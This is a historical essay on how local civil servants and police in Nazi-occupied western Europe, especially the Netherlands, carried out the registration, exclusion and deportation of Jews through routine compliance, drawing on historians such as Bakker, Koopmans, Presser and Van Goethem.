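# How civil servants and police carried out Nazi occupation policy through routine compliance

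## How Germany governed occupied countries through their own officials

During the Second World War, the German authorities in much of occupied Europe relied on local civil servants and police to register, arrest and transport the Jewish population. Most of these officials had held their posts before the Germans arrived, and most were not Nazis. A town-hall clerk filled in the register because that was his job, and a constable went to the addresses on a list because his superintendent had given it to him. Routine compliance means carrying out an occupier's measures as part of one's normal job, without sharing the aim behind them.

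Germany depended on local officials because it had so few people of its own in the occupied countries. The European Holocaust Research Infrastructure's *General Introduction Part II*, by the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, puts the German police in 1942 at about 7,400 men in France, 4,700 in the Netherlands and 1,800 in Belgium. France had about 100,000 policemen, some 30,000 of them in the Paris region, or more than thirteen for every German one. The Germans also had a resistance movement to fight. The three German forces were closer in size relative to the Jewish populations, with roughly one man for every 43 Jews in France, 37 in Belgium and 30 in the Netherlands. But the German police still needed local files to find the addresses of the people they were sent to arrest.

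### Supervision instead of replacement

German administrators used the term *Aufsichtsverwaltung*, or supervisory administration, for a system in which a small German staff directed the existing national administration instead of replacing it. Werner Best, an SS lawyer who held a senior post in the military administration in Paris, toured the other occupied democracies except Luxembourg and wrote a report comparing how Germany ran them. According to Venema's *Supreme Courts Under Nazi Occupation* (2022), Best's definition was that the staff supervised and guided loyally cooperating agencies, which remained responsible for the administration. One of his maxims was *Wenig regieren*, "govern little". Because those agencies remained responsible, a clerk could receive an order from his own ministry or mayor in the usual form.

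Venema, however, treats Best's theory as mostly an academic exercise and thinks that practical problems, racial prejudice and rivalry between German agencies determined how each country was run. Germany left local officials in place because it lacked the staff and money to administer everything directly, and because people obeyed their own authorities more readily than a foreign army. German administrators, many of them lawyers, also knew Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, which required an occupier to respect existing law as far as possible.

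Mazur (1997), in *Organisationsstrukturen der deutschen Besatzungsverwaltungen in Frankreich, Belgien und den Niederlanden*, distinguishes between supervising a national administration and taking it over or carrying out measures directly. He finds neither approach in pure form in France, Belgium or the Netherlands. Supervision predominated at the lower and middle levels, where the clerks and constables worked. The Germans intervened more at the top, most of all in the Netherlands, where their civil administration employed 1,596 officials in 1941 and about 2,000 a year later.

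Mazur also borrows an argument from the sociologist Cornelis Lammers about supervisors and the people they supervise. A supervisor needs facts and detailed local knowledge, and gets most of them from the people he is supposed to control. If he pushes too hard, they delay or withhold information, and his own superiors blame him for the disorder. He therefore has a reason to keep them willing, and will sometimes plead their case higher up. On this account, local officials had some bargaining power in principle. The argument assumes a single chain of command with agreed goals, but Mazur points out that the German occupation administrations did not have one.

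In Poland the Germans ruled by terror. They pushed the Polish authorities aside, plundered the economy and made war on the civilian population, whom they regarded as racially inferior and in the way of German settlement. SS and police units followed the army in and carried out mass shootings and deportations. Governing this way takes far more force and leaves less use for a cooperative national civil service.

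### Who governed the six countries

Hitler appointed the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart as Reich Commissioner, the civilian ruler of the Netherlands. Four commissioners-general under him supervised the Dutch ministries. One of them, Hanns Rauter, was also Higher SS and Police Leader, which made him the representative of the SS chief Heinrich Himmler and commander of the German police in the country. The Dutch cabinet had fled to London, so the secretaries-general, the highest permanent civil servants, ran the ministries. Norway also had a Reich Commissioner, Josef Terboven, and from February 1942 a government under the Norwegian fascist Vidkun Quisling.

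Belgium's ministers had likewise gone to London and left secretaries-general behind, but the German army governed Belgium, under General Alexander von Falkenhausen and his head of administration, Eggert Reeder. The army also governed northern and western France, but the French state survived. Its government, at Vichy under Marshal Philippe Pétain, passed anti-Jewish laws that applied in both the occupied zone and the unoccupied south. In May 1942 Himmler sent a Higher SS and Police Leader, Karl Oberg, to France, where he took control of German police matters from the generals. Civilian and military rule differed partly in purpose. Mazur describes the generals as concerned chiefly with order, war production and defence, whereas the Reich Commissioner in the Netherlands also had the task of winning the Dutch over to Nazism.

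Denmark's government stayed in office until August 1943. According to a prosecutor at the Nuremberg tribunal, in a transcript published by Harvard Law School, the Germans set up no formal occupation authority there. They pressed their demands through their diplomatic mission and the Danish Nazi Party. Werner Best, the chief German representative from late 1942, ran the one country that, in Mazur's judgment, more or less fitted the pure type of supervisory administration. Hungary was Germany's ally until German troops occupied it in March 1944. Its regent, Miklós Horthy, stayed in place and appointed a new government, and the Hungarian ministries and gendarmerie kept working.

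### From definition to train

In most of these countries persecution moved through the same steps. The authorities defined who counted as a Jew, registered those people, excluded them from jobs, marked them, arrested them, held them in a transit camp and put them on a train. (In Denmark the first four steps never happened.)

A few lawyers were enough to define who counted as a Jew. The Germans did this by decree in the Netherlands and Belgium, while Vichy wrote its own statutes in October 1940 and June 1941. Registering Jews required many more people, nearly all of them local. In Amsterdam, municipal officials counted the city's Jews and marked the numbers on a map, according to the German educational site Lernen aus der Geschichte. The 1941 registration covered everyone in the Netherlands with even one Jewish grandparent. Dismissing Jewish staff required the cooperation of whoever headed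 the office or school. Jews were first marked by a "J" on their identity cards, which let any policeman, Dutch or German, identify them in the street by asking for papers. The yellow star followed in 1942, but it was never imposed in the part of France that Germany had at first left unoccupied.

The Germans relied on local police for arrests to very different degrees in France, the Netherlands and Belgium. According to the EHRI chapter, of the 80,000 Jews from France who did not survive, at least 61% either came into German hands through the regular French police or died in internment camps that French authorities ran. The Dutch regular police, alone or as the main force, arrested about 24% of the Jews deported from the Netherlands. Belgian authorities and police took part directly in about 17% of the deportations from Belgium. German units and local Nazis could evidently make many of the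 arrests themselves. Compiling the registers without local officials would have been much harder, because the work required clerks in every town hall who knew the existing files.

Theodor Dannecker, the SS officer for Jewish affairs in Paris, met French police and prefecture officials on 7 July 1942 to plan the arrest and deportation of Jews. They agreed to sort the central card index by neighbourhood and pass the cards through the head of the municipal police to the local commissioners, whose men would make the arrests. French police would then guard the trains, each carrying 1,000 people, and the Germans would add a lieutenant and eight men to the escort.

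### The deportation targets and the story of labour in the East

Adolf Eichmann's office in Berlin set the deportation figures for western Europe. Eichmann organised the deportations for the Reich Security Main Office, the SS headquarters of the security police. Dannecker (1942), in *Future Deportation of Jews in France*, recorded a meeting there on 11 June which set the number of Jews to be deported at 15,000 from the Netherlands, 10,000 from Belgium and 100,000 from France, including the unoccupied zone. The participants wanted the French state to pay for the transports and to pass a law taking French nationality from Jews living outside France. By 22 June the figures had changed, and Eichmann (1942), in *Letter on the Beginning of Deportations from Western Europe*, told the Foreign Ministry to expect 40,000 deportees from occupied France, 40,000 from the Netherlands and 10,000 from Belgium.

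Eichmann gave no reason for changing the quota. The new French figure excluded the unoccupied zone, where, he and Dannecker noted on 1 July, the French government was making more and more difficulties. Berlin probably shifted more of the quota to the country where German police could act most freely.

Both men presented the deportations as labour service. Eichmann's subject line was "Labor mobilization", and the June meeting had limited the transports to people between 16 and 40, though up to 10% could be unfit for work. Dannecker gave French officials a similar account at the July meeting, where he went through the work shoes, blankets and tin plates each deportee was to have, and the 15 days of food for each convoy. The representative of the Seine prefecture "saw no problems with any of this".

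In early July 1942, an official who wanted to believe that deported Jews were going to labour camps could still do so, but this became harder within weeks. On 6 July Dannecker reported that Pierre Laval, the head of the Vichy government, had proposed deporting children under 16 with their families from the unoccupied zone, and he asked Berlin for permission. Berlin agreed to take children of all ages, according to a Klarsfeld Foundation text reproduced by PHDN, a French website on Holocaust history. In August the French authorities handed over more than 10,000 foreign and stateless Jews from the unoccupied zone, including old people and children. At the end of that month Bishop Pierre-Marie Théas of Montauban had a pastoral letter read in his churches. It said the Jews were being sent to "an unknown destination with the prospect of the gravest ...", as quoted by Griffioen and Zeller in *The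 Netherlands*.

Many Dutch Jews themselves still thought "work in the East" was better than the concentration camp at Mauthausen, which they knew meant death. A constable in Paris or Amsterdam that summer probably knew nothing definite about gas chambers. But a constable who had put infants and bedridden people on a train had seen for himself that the official explanation, that deportees were going to work, was false.

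### The six countries in numbers

The death rate is the share of Jews living in a country when the occupation began who died as a result of the persecution. It can differ widely from the share deported. For example, most of the Jews whom the Germans deported from Denmark came back.

| Country | Jewish population | Deported | Killed | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 107,000 | 102,000–104,000 | about 74% |
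| Belgium | 66,000 | just over 25,000 | about 25,000 | about 38% |
| France | 320,000 | about 76,000 | about 80,000 | about 25% |
| Norway | 1,700–2,100 | about 770 | 735–765 | 35–45% |
| Denmark | 7,800 | about 470 | about 60 | under 1% |
| Hungary (wartime borders) | 825,000 | about 440,000 | about 550,000 | about 67% |

The Dutch, Belgian and French rows follow Griffioen and Zeller, except for the number deported from France. Denmark's population and deaths come from a table by Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial. The other figures are commonly used, rounded numbers. All are estimates, since no master list of the dead exists, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum points out in *Jewish Losses during the Holocaust*.

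Estimates of the death toll differ partly because they include different categories of deaths. The usual Dutch figure of 102,000 covers people who died after deportation. Griffioen and Zeller reach 104,000 by adding suicides, deaths in camps and prisons inside the Netherlands, and people who died in hiding or in flight. The French death toll exceeds the number of deportees because it similarly includes the many people who died in internment camps in France.

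Jewish population figures vary with the year and with the definition of a Jew. At the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where German officials discussed the deportation of Europe's Jews, they used a figure of 160,800 for the Netherlands, which included people with a single Jewish grandparent. Their figures for France, in the copy of the protocol held by Legal Tools, add up to 865,000, well over twice any modern estimate. The figure of 825,000 for Hungary dates from 1941, and the country's death toll includes people who died before the German occupation.

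Estimates of Jewish deaths by country differ mostly because of how historians treat refugees and borders. More than 90% of the Jews in Belgium were immigrants or refugees, and a historian can count a German Jew deported from Antwerp as a Belgian loss or a German one. Raul Hilberg, in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1985), assigns refugees to the country from which the Germans deported them and gives 24,000 deaths for Belgium. Yad Vashem gives 28,900, which would raise the Belgian death rate to 44%. Hilberg's total for Hungary is 180,000 because he uses the borders of 1937, which exclude the territory that Hungary later took from its neighbours. On any of these counts, the death rate in the Netherlands is far higher than in Belgium and France, partly because of the German police's freedom of action there. The rates for Norway and Belgium are too close to rank.

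### Compliance and ideological collaboration

Venema uses the historian Philip Morgan's distinction between collaboration, a neutral term for working with the occupier, and collaborationism, which means doing so out of shared ideology or for selfish reasons. Routine compliance is a slightly different category, because it includes people who cooperated for selfish reasons without sharing the occupier's aims. It would include a registrar who cooperated to protect his pension, but not Xavier Vallat, the first head of Vichy's commissariat for Jewish affairs, who was a committed antisemite.

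It is hard to tell whether an individual official acted from routine compliance or conviction, because the record of an arrest doesn't show what the constable thought of it. This is especially difficult in France, where officials served a French government that itself wanted Jews out of public life, and some of them surely agreed. Still, the German police saw the difference in practice in the Netherlands. In September 1942 they used the regular Dutch police for evening house-to-house arrests, found within a few weeks that the men were growing reluctant, and replaced them with special units of Dutch Nazis.

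Many senior officials thought local fascists would replace them if they left. They stayed in office in 1940 partly to keep movements such as the Dutch NSB, or Rex and the Flemish VNV in Belgium, from taking over the administration.

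## The law of occupation and the instructions to stay at post

Officials who stayed in office to keep local fascists out also had a legal argument for working with the Germans. It rested on the Hague Regulations of 1907, the rules on land warfare that set out what an army may do in territory it occupies. The Dutch and Belgian governments had based their prewar instructions to officials on these rules. In June 1940 Eggert Reeder told the Belgian secretaries-general that the German military administration also intended to follow them.

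Two articles bore most directly on anti-Jewish measures. Under Article 43, an occupier who has in fact taken over authority must do what he can to restore and maintain public order and public life. He must also respect the country's existing laws unless "absolutely prevented". Article 46 requires him to respect family honour and rights, people's lives, private property, religious convictions and worship.

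Van Goethem (2006), in *La convention de La Haye, la collaboration administrative en Belgique*, describes the Regulations as a working arrangement in which the occupier accepts limits on his power and in return expects the population and its officials to behave "correctly" and leave the fighting to soldiers. The Regulations have no place for civil resistance. According to Bakker (2020), in *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend*, they even allowed the Dutch authorities to suppress it, and the authorities did so.

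### The argument for carrying out German measures

Officials reasoned that they should carry out the occupier's measures because the occupier held lawful authority and an orderly administration served the population. The Regulations give some support to each of these claims, but not enough to justify the persecution of the Jews.

Article 43 recognises that the occupier has power in fact but does not make him the lawful government. Dutch officials never settled whose authority they were exercising. In *Bureaucratisch gedrag in een ministerloos tijdperk*, a study of how Dutch ministries helped send workers to Germany, Koopmans (1969) found three opinions among senior officials. One secretary-general believed he was standing in for his minister in London. Another thought that Dutch civil servants had temporarily become German ones. A third felt he had to serve both the occupier and the Netherlands,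 but refused to equate the Netherlands with the government in exile. Koopmans found no sign that they ever discussed the matter together.

Keeping order often did serve the population. During the German occupation of 1914–1918, the Brussels police enforced German rules on rationing and the black market, which helped to feed the city, even though offenders could end up before German courts. But this justification also implied a limit on what the occupier could demand. In March 1916 a senior Brussels prosecutor, Barthélémi Jottrand, wrote to the German governor-general that Belgian officials stayed at work for the sake of the population, not the occupier, and that the Germans therefore could not make them hand over compatriots wanted for political or military reasons. The governor-general accepted exceptions of this kind that October.

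The anti-Jewish decrees fail Jottrand's test more clearly than the cases he had in mind. Registering and arresting Jews did nothing to restore public order, and no emergency prevented the Germans from respecting the laws that protected Jews as they did everyone else.

It is also doubtful whether Article 43 binds officials at all. It places duties only on the occupier, who must restore order and respect the law. An official's duty to obey therefore had to come from his own country's law. Belgium's highest court, the Court of Cassation, found such a duty in May 1916. Parliament had accepted the Hague Convention by statute in 1910, so in the court's view Belgian authorities had to carry out German orders issued under Article 43, even when these conflicted with another Belgian law. Van Goethem calls this the maximalist reading.

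Even on the maximalist reading, officials were obliged to carry out only those measures that complied with Article 43. But the court added that Belgian judges could not decide whether a German measure complied, so no one on the Belgian side could enforce that limit. The court abandoned that part of its ruling in December 1918, after the Germans had left.

Jean Vossen, the secretary-general of the Belgian Interior Ministry in 1940, held the narrower view that an official should do nothing that might break Belgian criminal law. When the Germans told gendarmes in Charleroi to search homes for firearms, Vossen listed the Belgian laws this would violate and said he would give up his duties if the order stood. The Germans dropped the order. They pushed him aside in February 1941, and the more accommodating Gerard Romsée took over the ministry.

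In July 1941 General von Falkenhausen gave Romsée the maximalist reading of occupation law, writing that Belgian police had to carry out his decisions even without any basis in Belgian law. In the same letter he accepted that they might have scruples about certain arrests, and said that German police would make those arrests instead. Some historians find the letter incoherent, but Van Goethem reads it as a rule followed by an exception, and thinks Belgian officials could have used the exception to protect Jews in 1942. His reading fits the text better, and it implies that even the German interpretation of the law did not oblige Belgian police to arrest Jews.

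Dutch officials also objected on legal grounds when they wanted to. In December 1941 the Germans planned to lock up Dutch workers who had walked out of their jobs in Germany. Several mayors, mostly in the north, refused to pass the instructions on to their police. The secretary-general of the Interior backed them, and the German security police took over the arrests. The Ministry of Social Affairs, which had been pressing the unemployed to work in Germany, complained that the plan had no legal basis. The Reich Commissioner's staff admitted that their own labour decree did not cover the arrests, and cited "the general tasks of the police" instead.

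Dutch officials applied the law less strictly when a measure concerned Jews. According to an article in the historical journal *Bijdragen en Mededelingen betreffende de Geschiedenis der Nederlanden. Deel 105*, the secretaries-general offered the Germans loyal cooperation in May 1940 if they pursued no anti-Jewish policy, accepted the Hague Regulations as binding and kept the NSB out of power. But when the Germans ordered the registration of Jews in 1941, national, provincial and local administrators considered the occupier entitled to impose it, Bakker writes in *Boekhouders van de Holocaust*, his book on Dutch officials and the persecution of Jews.

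Registration was probably the hardest measure to object to under Article 46, since a form about someone's grandparents did not by itself take property or threaten a life. Confiscation and deportation clearly broke the article, but the register already existed by the time officials faced those measures.

### The Dutch Instructions of 1937

The Dutch government had tried to prepare its officials for occupation. In May 1937 the cabinet approved Instructions (*Aanwijzingen*) on how to act after an enemy invasion, which largely adapted the Hague Regulations for Dutch use. It classified them as secret and sent them to the ministries, the royal commissioners in the provinces and the mayors of all 1,054 municipalities. Bakker (2020) recounts in *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering* that most recipients first read the document only after the surrender, with some surprise.

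Article 1 of the 31-article instructions required officials to stay at their posts in the interest of the population and do their work as well as possible, unless staying would benefit the enemy "much more" than their own people. Article 7 restated the Hague Regulations' bans on murder and plunder and their requirement to respect family ties and religious belief. Article 20 prohibited evacuations that amounted to deportation on any considerable scale, whether to punish people, coerce them or put them to work elsewhere.

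Officials and historians have quoted Article 1 most often. Bakker explains that most officials stayed, so the article that told them to stay was the useful one to quote. The article still shapes how Dutch historians describe the period. In an interview about his doctoral thesis, quoted in NL Times' *Dutch officials cooperated closely with German occupiers during WWII* (2023), the historian Gert Jan van Setten summed up the officials' attitude as making the best of things in the interest of the population, and added that the Dutch government had given them this task. He was speaking about administrative law and had not studied the persecution of the Jews, but his summary of the government's instructions leaves out their limits.

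The exception in Article 1 was also a weak safeguard. It required an official to consider the whole effect of his staying, so a mayor could weigh food distribution, schools and poor relief for an entire town against the harm to its Jewish residents, and conclude every time that he should stay. Bakker objects, correctly, that the text of the Instructions protected the whole population and did not allow officials to divide it into Jews and others. But a calculation of overall benefit makes it easy to sacrifice a small group unless other rules forbid some acts whatever their benefit, as Articles 7 and 20 did.

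Bakker and Koopmans disagree about whether the Instructions covered the deportation of the Jews. Bakker cites Article 20 to reject the officials' excuse that the Instructions did not cover it. Koopmans thinks the document was not designed for this sort of occupation. For example, it forbade railway staff to carry enemy troops, munitions or war material, but did not mention trains taking Jews to the transit camp at Westerbork. He remarks that in 1937 only someone with a bizarre imagination could have thought of such a thing.

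Koopmans is surely right about what the drafters foresaw, but Bakker's reading of their wording is more convincing. Removing people to work elsewhere was one of the purposes that Article 20 prohibited, so even officials who believed the German story of labour service had a written rule against the deportations, and those who did not believe it had more reason to refuse.

Few senior officials took the Instructions seriously. In testimony to a postwar parliamentary inquiry, which Koopmans draws on, several called them badly conceived, useless or unimportant. The Instructions had apparently been poorly distributed among senior staff, and the secretaries-general never discussed them as a group. One secretary-general learned only in 1943 that they were still in force.

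The Instructions might have helped Dutch officials in 1941, when they argued with German officials about the workers whom the labour exchanges sent to build airfields. The Hague Regulations barred an occupier from forcing people to take part in military operations against their own country, and the two sides disputed whether this also barred him from making them prepare such operations. The Germans cited the jurist Lassa Oppenheim, and the international law expert at the Dutch Foreign Ministry agreed with them. The Instructions had already rejected Oppenheim's view and counted the building of trenches and fortifications as military operations. No Dutch official brought this up, even though it was their own government's position.

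### Silence from London and the Commentary of 1943

The government in exile did not remind its officials of the Instructions until 1943. In the first years it sent them no direct guidance, even by courier, although a route through Switzerland was still open. The prime minister thought senior officials should keep up with the government's broadcasts on Radio Oranje, its station in London. The acting head of Social Affairs said after the war that he would have welcomed contact with London, though whether he would have agreed with the gentlemen there was "another matter".

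The correction to the Instructions came from inside the occupied Netherlands. Two dismissed senior officials, L.H.N. Bosch van Rosenthal and M.L. van Holthe tot Echten, and the international lawyer J. Verzijl wrote a Commentary on the Instructions, which listed matters on which officials must never cooperate. These included forced labour, hostage-taking and, in Article 8, the persecution of the Jews. Prime Minister Pieter Gerbrandy announced that the government endorsed the Commentary, and Radio Oranje broadcast it on 2 and 21 October 1943.

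Bakker finds that the broadcasts had no effect. The Germans deported another 16,000 Jews after them, and the trains ran until September 1944. He suggests that officials may have felt no urgency, or that the Commentary clashed with the policy of the secretaries-general. According to Koopmans, officials in The Hague found it rather "theoretical", since it told them to refuse anything that helped the German war effort and by then almost every measure did. That objection is partly valid for a food office or a labour exchange, but not for Article 8, which was specific and easy to follow.

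The Commentary's lateness is probably the better explanation. By Bakker's figure, the Germans had already deported roughly 85% of the Jews they would deport from the Netherlands, and the registration that made this possible was more than two years old. The broadcasts are therefore weak evidence of what a clear prohibition would have achieved in January 1941.

### What the Belgian government left behind

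Belgian officials had much better access to their instructions. The country had lived through one German occupation, and from 1935 its governments planned for another. Under a royal decree of 1936, every official received a civil mobilisation booklet containing the full text of the Hague Convention and, on page 16, rules for "conduct before the enemy". Officials were to offer no resistance, follow the Hague Regulations and, if the Germans asked, sign a promise to work loyally. But they had to stop work if the occupier tried to impose acts "incompatible with their duties of loyalty to the fatherland". In that case they were to consult their superiors and follow their written orders.

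On 10 May 1940, the day of the invasion, the Belgian parliament passed a law that obliged nearly all officials and judges to stay at their posts. The law also allowed an official whom the war had cut off from his superiors to exercise their authority in urgent cases, and the secretaries-general relied on this to govern without ministers. On 12 June they agreed with the Germans that Belgian authorities would carry out ordinances issued within the framework of the Hague Convention in the same way as Belgian laws. They did not agree on who would decide whether an ordinance fell within that framework, which left room for the later Belgian formula of passive execution.

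The rule about written orders could make compliance safer because, according to Van Goethem, a subordinate who obeyed one escaped criminal liability. It could also expose superiors who did not want to sign. In August 1941 Colonel Oscar Dethise of the gendarmerie asked Romsée and the secretary-general of Justice, Gaston Schuind, for written orders on arrests for the Germans, and told Schuind that he would go on refusing until he had one. Neither man answered. They had merely circulated von Falkenhausen's letter "for information", which Van Goethem compares to Pontius Pilate washing his hands. Charles Collard, the chief prosecutor at the Brussels appeal court, refused to pass the letter on to his prosecutors and observed that the Germans had so far given way whenever Belgian authorities refused such orders.

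### The Dutch and Norwegian supreme courts

In January 1942 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled, much as the Belgian court had in 1916, that judges could not test German decrees against the Hague Regulations. It gave the decrees the standing of Dutch statutes, which judges had no power to review either. By then Seyss-Inquart had dismissed the court's Jewish president, Lodewijk Visser, and Visser's colleagues had stayed on. After the ruling, a registrar or policeman who thought a decree unlawful could not expect a Dutch court to agree with him.

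The judges of Norway's Supreme Court, by contrast, resigned together in December 1940. Reich Commissioner Terboven had recently denied that Norwegian courts could review the validity of his decrees, and the judges considered such review part of their duty. Norway had a long tradition of judicial review and the Netherlands had none, so the Dutch judges were partly following habit. But they also chose to treat a foreign commissioner's decree as if it were an act of the Dutch parliament.

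Resignation also had drawbacks. When Belgian judges collectively stopped work in early 1918, the Germans brought in their own courts and the legal system fell into deep disorder, which helps to explain why the Belgian instructions of 1936 favoured staying. In Norway, Terboven replaced the judges who resigned with others who would serve under him, and the resignations did not prevent the arrest of Norwegian Jews two years later. But officials who carried out his decrees could not claim that the country's lawful judges had upheld them.

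## The Netherlands: declarations, registers and police arrests

On 28 August 1940, three and a half months after the Dutch surrender, Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner-general for administration and justice, told the Dutch secretaries-general that public bodies must no longer appoint or promote anyone of Jewish blood. This was the first German order to keep Jews out of the whole Dutch public service. Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies* describes a secret oral order, while Presser (1965), in *Ondergang*, describes a letter. Jacques Presser, a Jewish history teacher in Amsterdam who lost his own post that autumn, later reconstructed the officials' response from the minutes of their meetings.

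### Protest and compliance, August to October 1940

On 12 August the secretaries-general heard that the Germans had rejected a candidate for the pilotage service because his wife was "not Aryan". Some of them wanted to take a stand. Their chairman, A.M. Snouck Hurgronje, thought official steps undesirable, but he thought the group would have to insist that the Germans introduce such measures by decree. So they were already concerned with the proper form of the exclusion two weeks before Wimmer's order arrived.

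On 30 August they agreed to tell Wimmer that they would have to accept his decision, but did so reluctantly because the Netherlands had no Jewish question. They also warned him that too many people would have to carry out the order for it to stay secret, and that the news would irritate the public. Five days later they noticed that they had forgotten to mention Article 5 of the Constitution, which opened every public office to every Dutch national. Most of the group concluded that they could not cooperate with the order "in this form", but Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general of the Interior, read the article more narrowly. The group decided to raise the matter with Wimmer, but Presser found no direct record of the conversation.

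Meanwhile Frederiks's ministry worked out how to apply the order. On 10 September one of its section heads told a German official that he had consulted the Nuremberg Laws, Germany's race laws of 1935, and suggested following their definition of a Jew as closely as possible. A week later Frederiks informed Wimmer that the ministries needed guidance on who counted as Jewish. He enclosed a circular to his colleagues with rules taken from a German note. Neither man argues for excluding Jews in the passages Presser quotes from these letters. They seem to have treated the missing definition as an ordinary personnel problem, and their solution made the order workable.

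Frederiks opened his circular of 30 September to the provincial executives by writing that he had "the honor to inform" them of Wimmer's instruction. One Jewish grandparent, or a Jewish or partly Jewish spouse, was enough to exclude a candidate. An official who married someone Jewish or partly Jewish would lose his job at once. The ban covered schools, honorary posts and private foundations in which a public body had a share. Frederiks asked the provinces to inform even the boards of polders and peat districts. He also recommended urging the people concerned to state whether they and their spouses were of Jewish blood.

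Under a second circular, of 3 October, offices had to submit lists of all such people by 1 November or report that they employed none. In Amsterdam and The Hague, the town clerks, S.J. van Lier and J.J. Boasson, signed the copies. Both were Jewish, and their names reassured some readers.

In a letter that Bakker quotes, Reich Commissioner Seyss-Inquart later told Hitler that Dutch officials were difficult, like all Dutch people. One had to negotiate with them at length, he wrote, and they thought for a long time even after saying yes. But their no was never final, and "in the end they do what one wants". He added that they needed to cover themselves. Seyss-Inquart had an interest in telling Hitler that he had the Dutch under control, but the minutes of August and September support his description on nearly every point.

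### The Aryan declaration

In October 1940 every public employee, including unpaid trainee teachers, received one copy of form A and two of form B. Non-Jews signed form A. According to Joods Monument's *Aryan Declaration*, anyone with at least one grandparent who had belonged to the Jewish community had to submit form B by 26 October. Jewish employees also had to name their parents and grandparents and state their income and assets, according to *Ariërverklaring overheidspersoneel*. By 30 October the returned forms had identified 2,535 Jews in public service.

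Bakker counts more than 200,000 officials who received the declaration and fewer than ten who refused to sign. The number of refusals may be slightly higher if one includes teachers outside the state schools. Presser mentions a Christian school in The Hague where the entire staff refused, and the Amsterdam Lyceum, which never handed in its forms. N.H. de Graaf, who led a youth service at the Ministry of Social Affairs, had already resigned on 12 September, when the ministry began to require ancestry checks for new staff.

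No one in authority told officials to refuse, and many signed without much thought. When members asked one Christian education organisation for advice, it replied that people also stated their religion in the census every ten years. Others hesitated and then found a reason to sign. A senior official at the Finance Ministry recalled that a Jewish colleague had begged him to sign, because a refusal would make things harder for the Jews. The same official warned in a letter at the time that those involved would one day be deeply ashamed of their conduct.

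The law professors and their colleagues at Leiden University came closest to an organised refusal. Those who wanted to refuse, including the international lawyer Benjamin Telders, agreed to hold out if at least 25 of them remained. Only 18 did, so they signed the declaration too. Sixty professors also signed a protest that Telders had written. Such a threshold makes sense if small groups are easy to punish and achieve little, but it also meant that the doubts of a few colleagues decided the matter for everyone else.

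A wider refusal would not have hidden most Jewish officials, because the municipal population registers already recorded religion. The Germans removed the Jewish teachers of the Amsterdam Lyceum even without the school's declaration forms. But a wider refusal would have forced the Germans to search the registers themselves or order others to do it, while they were still presenting themselves as correct and moderate. Instead, the staff of each office sorted themselves into two groups within about a week.

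Some people saw at once where this would lead. The theologian Jan Koopmans (not the author of the study of Dutch ministries) wrote a pamphlet, *Bijna te laat!* ("Almost too late!"), which circulated in tens of thousands of copies. He told readers who had signed that they were now to some extent complicit, and predicted that the Jews would first lose their jobs and then their lives.

On 4 November Wimmer ordered the immediate removal of Jewish officials, who would keep their pay pending a final arrangement. The secretaries-general spent two meetings on the wording. On 15 November they agreed to say that Jewish staff were "provisionally" relieved of their duties, but three days later they removed the word "provisionally". Nine of the secretaries-general then signed a protest to Seyss-Inquart. They wrote that the order had caused them a serious conflict of conscience, but that they had decided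 to carry it out because it was temporary and served public order and safety.

The appeal to public order echoed Article 43 and made the measure look lawful. The argument was weak, since Jewish clerks and teachers had not disturbed public order, but the German authorities encouraged it. At a press conference they denied that the removals were permanent and conceded that permanent removals would break occupation law even on its broadest reading, yet the removals later became dismissals.

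Frederiks tried to limit the order's scope, protesting on 3 December that it did not cover elected municipal councillors. The Germans replied the next day that many mayors had already applied it to them. A secretary-general could bargain over the scope of an order only while the officials below him waited for the result.

### The Supreme Court and its president

Telders had also urged the Supreme Court to refuse the declaration. The justices discussed the form and signed it, on the ground that it did not violate international law. In *De Hoge Raad en de Tweede Wereldoorlog*, a speech he gave as president of the court, Corstens (2011) quotes a predecessor's objection that everyone knew what the forms were for. The justices could foresee that the Germans would use the forms to remove the court's president, Lodewijk Visser.

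The justices had a reason to keep quiet in October, because Wimmer had announced that Visser would immediately suffer "unpleasant consequences" if the court protested against the declaration. Corstens accepts that this threat contributed to their silence, but points out that it does not fully explain why they said nothing when the Germans suspended Visser on 23 November. Some justices feared that a protest would bring further measures against him. The law professor R.D. Kollewijn later found that excuse embarrassing, since Visser would have been indignant to learn that the court had stayed silent partly for his sake.

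Public protest was dangerous. On 26 November Rudolph Cleveringa, the dean of the Leiden law faculty, gave a speech honouring his dismissed Jewish colleague Eduard Meijers. The Germans arrested him the next day, held him for eight months and closed the university. But Cleveringa's students had typed out the speech overnight, and thousands of people read it within days.

The Supreme Court later protested to the Germans several times, and successfully refused to cooperate with labour conscription, but it never made these protests public. In 1943 one of the justices, Losecaat Vermeer, told Cleveringa that most of his colleagues disliked circulating their letters as the Belgian judges did, and saw it as securing a place in the "postwar heaven". Corstens thinks they misunderstood the purpose of a public protest. The letter to Wimmer was confidential, so it gave no example to a clerk or policeman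 who had doubts in 1940 and could have used one from the country's highest judges.

### Registering the whole Jewish population

The Germans were planning a general register of Jews before the secretaries-general had finished discussing appointments. Lernen aus der Geschichte reproduces a secret German letter of 3 September 1940 about a draft registration order. The letter's writer objected that the draft went further than Germany's main race law because it covered people with a single Jewish grandparent. The Germans kept the wide definition and issued the order in January 1941.

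Dutch municipalities carried out the registration of Jews. People of Jewish descent had to report to the authorities where they lived, and those who failed to do so risked prison. Town-hall staff processed the forms and sent them to the State Inspectorate of Population Registers in The Hague. When the inspectorate reported the results, reproduced by Lernen aus der Geschichte, it had 160,820 entries: 140,552 Jews, 14,549 "half-Jews" and 5,719 "quarter-Jews". It no longer expected the total to change significantly. At the Wannsee conference, German officials postponed deporting the two smaller groups, but used the data on the other 140,000 people to plan the transports.

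Officials handled gaps in the register as they would have in any other. In March 1941 the Interior Ministry wrote to the mayors about patients in sanatoriums and similar institutions who had no official guardian and could not register themselves. *Letter about the registration of "doubtful cases"*, from Lernen aus der Geschichte, refers to three earlier letters on the subject in February alone. The officials may well have regarded this as careful work, but it put people on the list who might otherwise have escaped it because they were too ill to report.

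Jacob Lentz, a civil servant under Frederiks, headed the inspectorate. Before the war he had helped build the Netherlands' exceptionally complete system of population records, in which each resident had a personal card that was forwarded when they moved to another municipality. He also wanted a compulsory identity card, but the Dutch government rejected the idea shortly before the invasion because it thought this did not suit a country that trusted its citizens. Lentz got the chance to introduce the card under the occupation.

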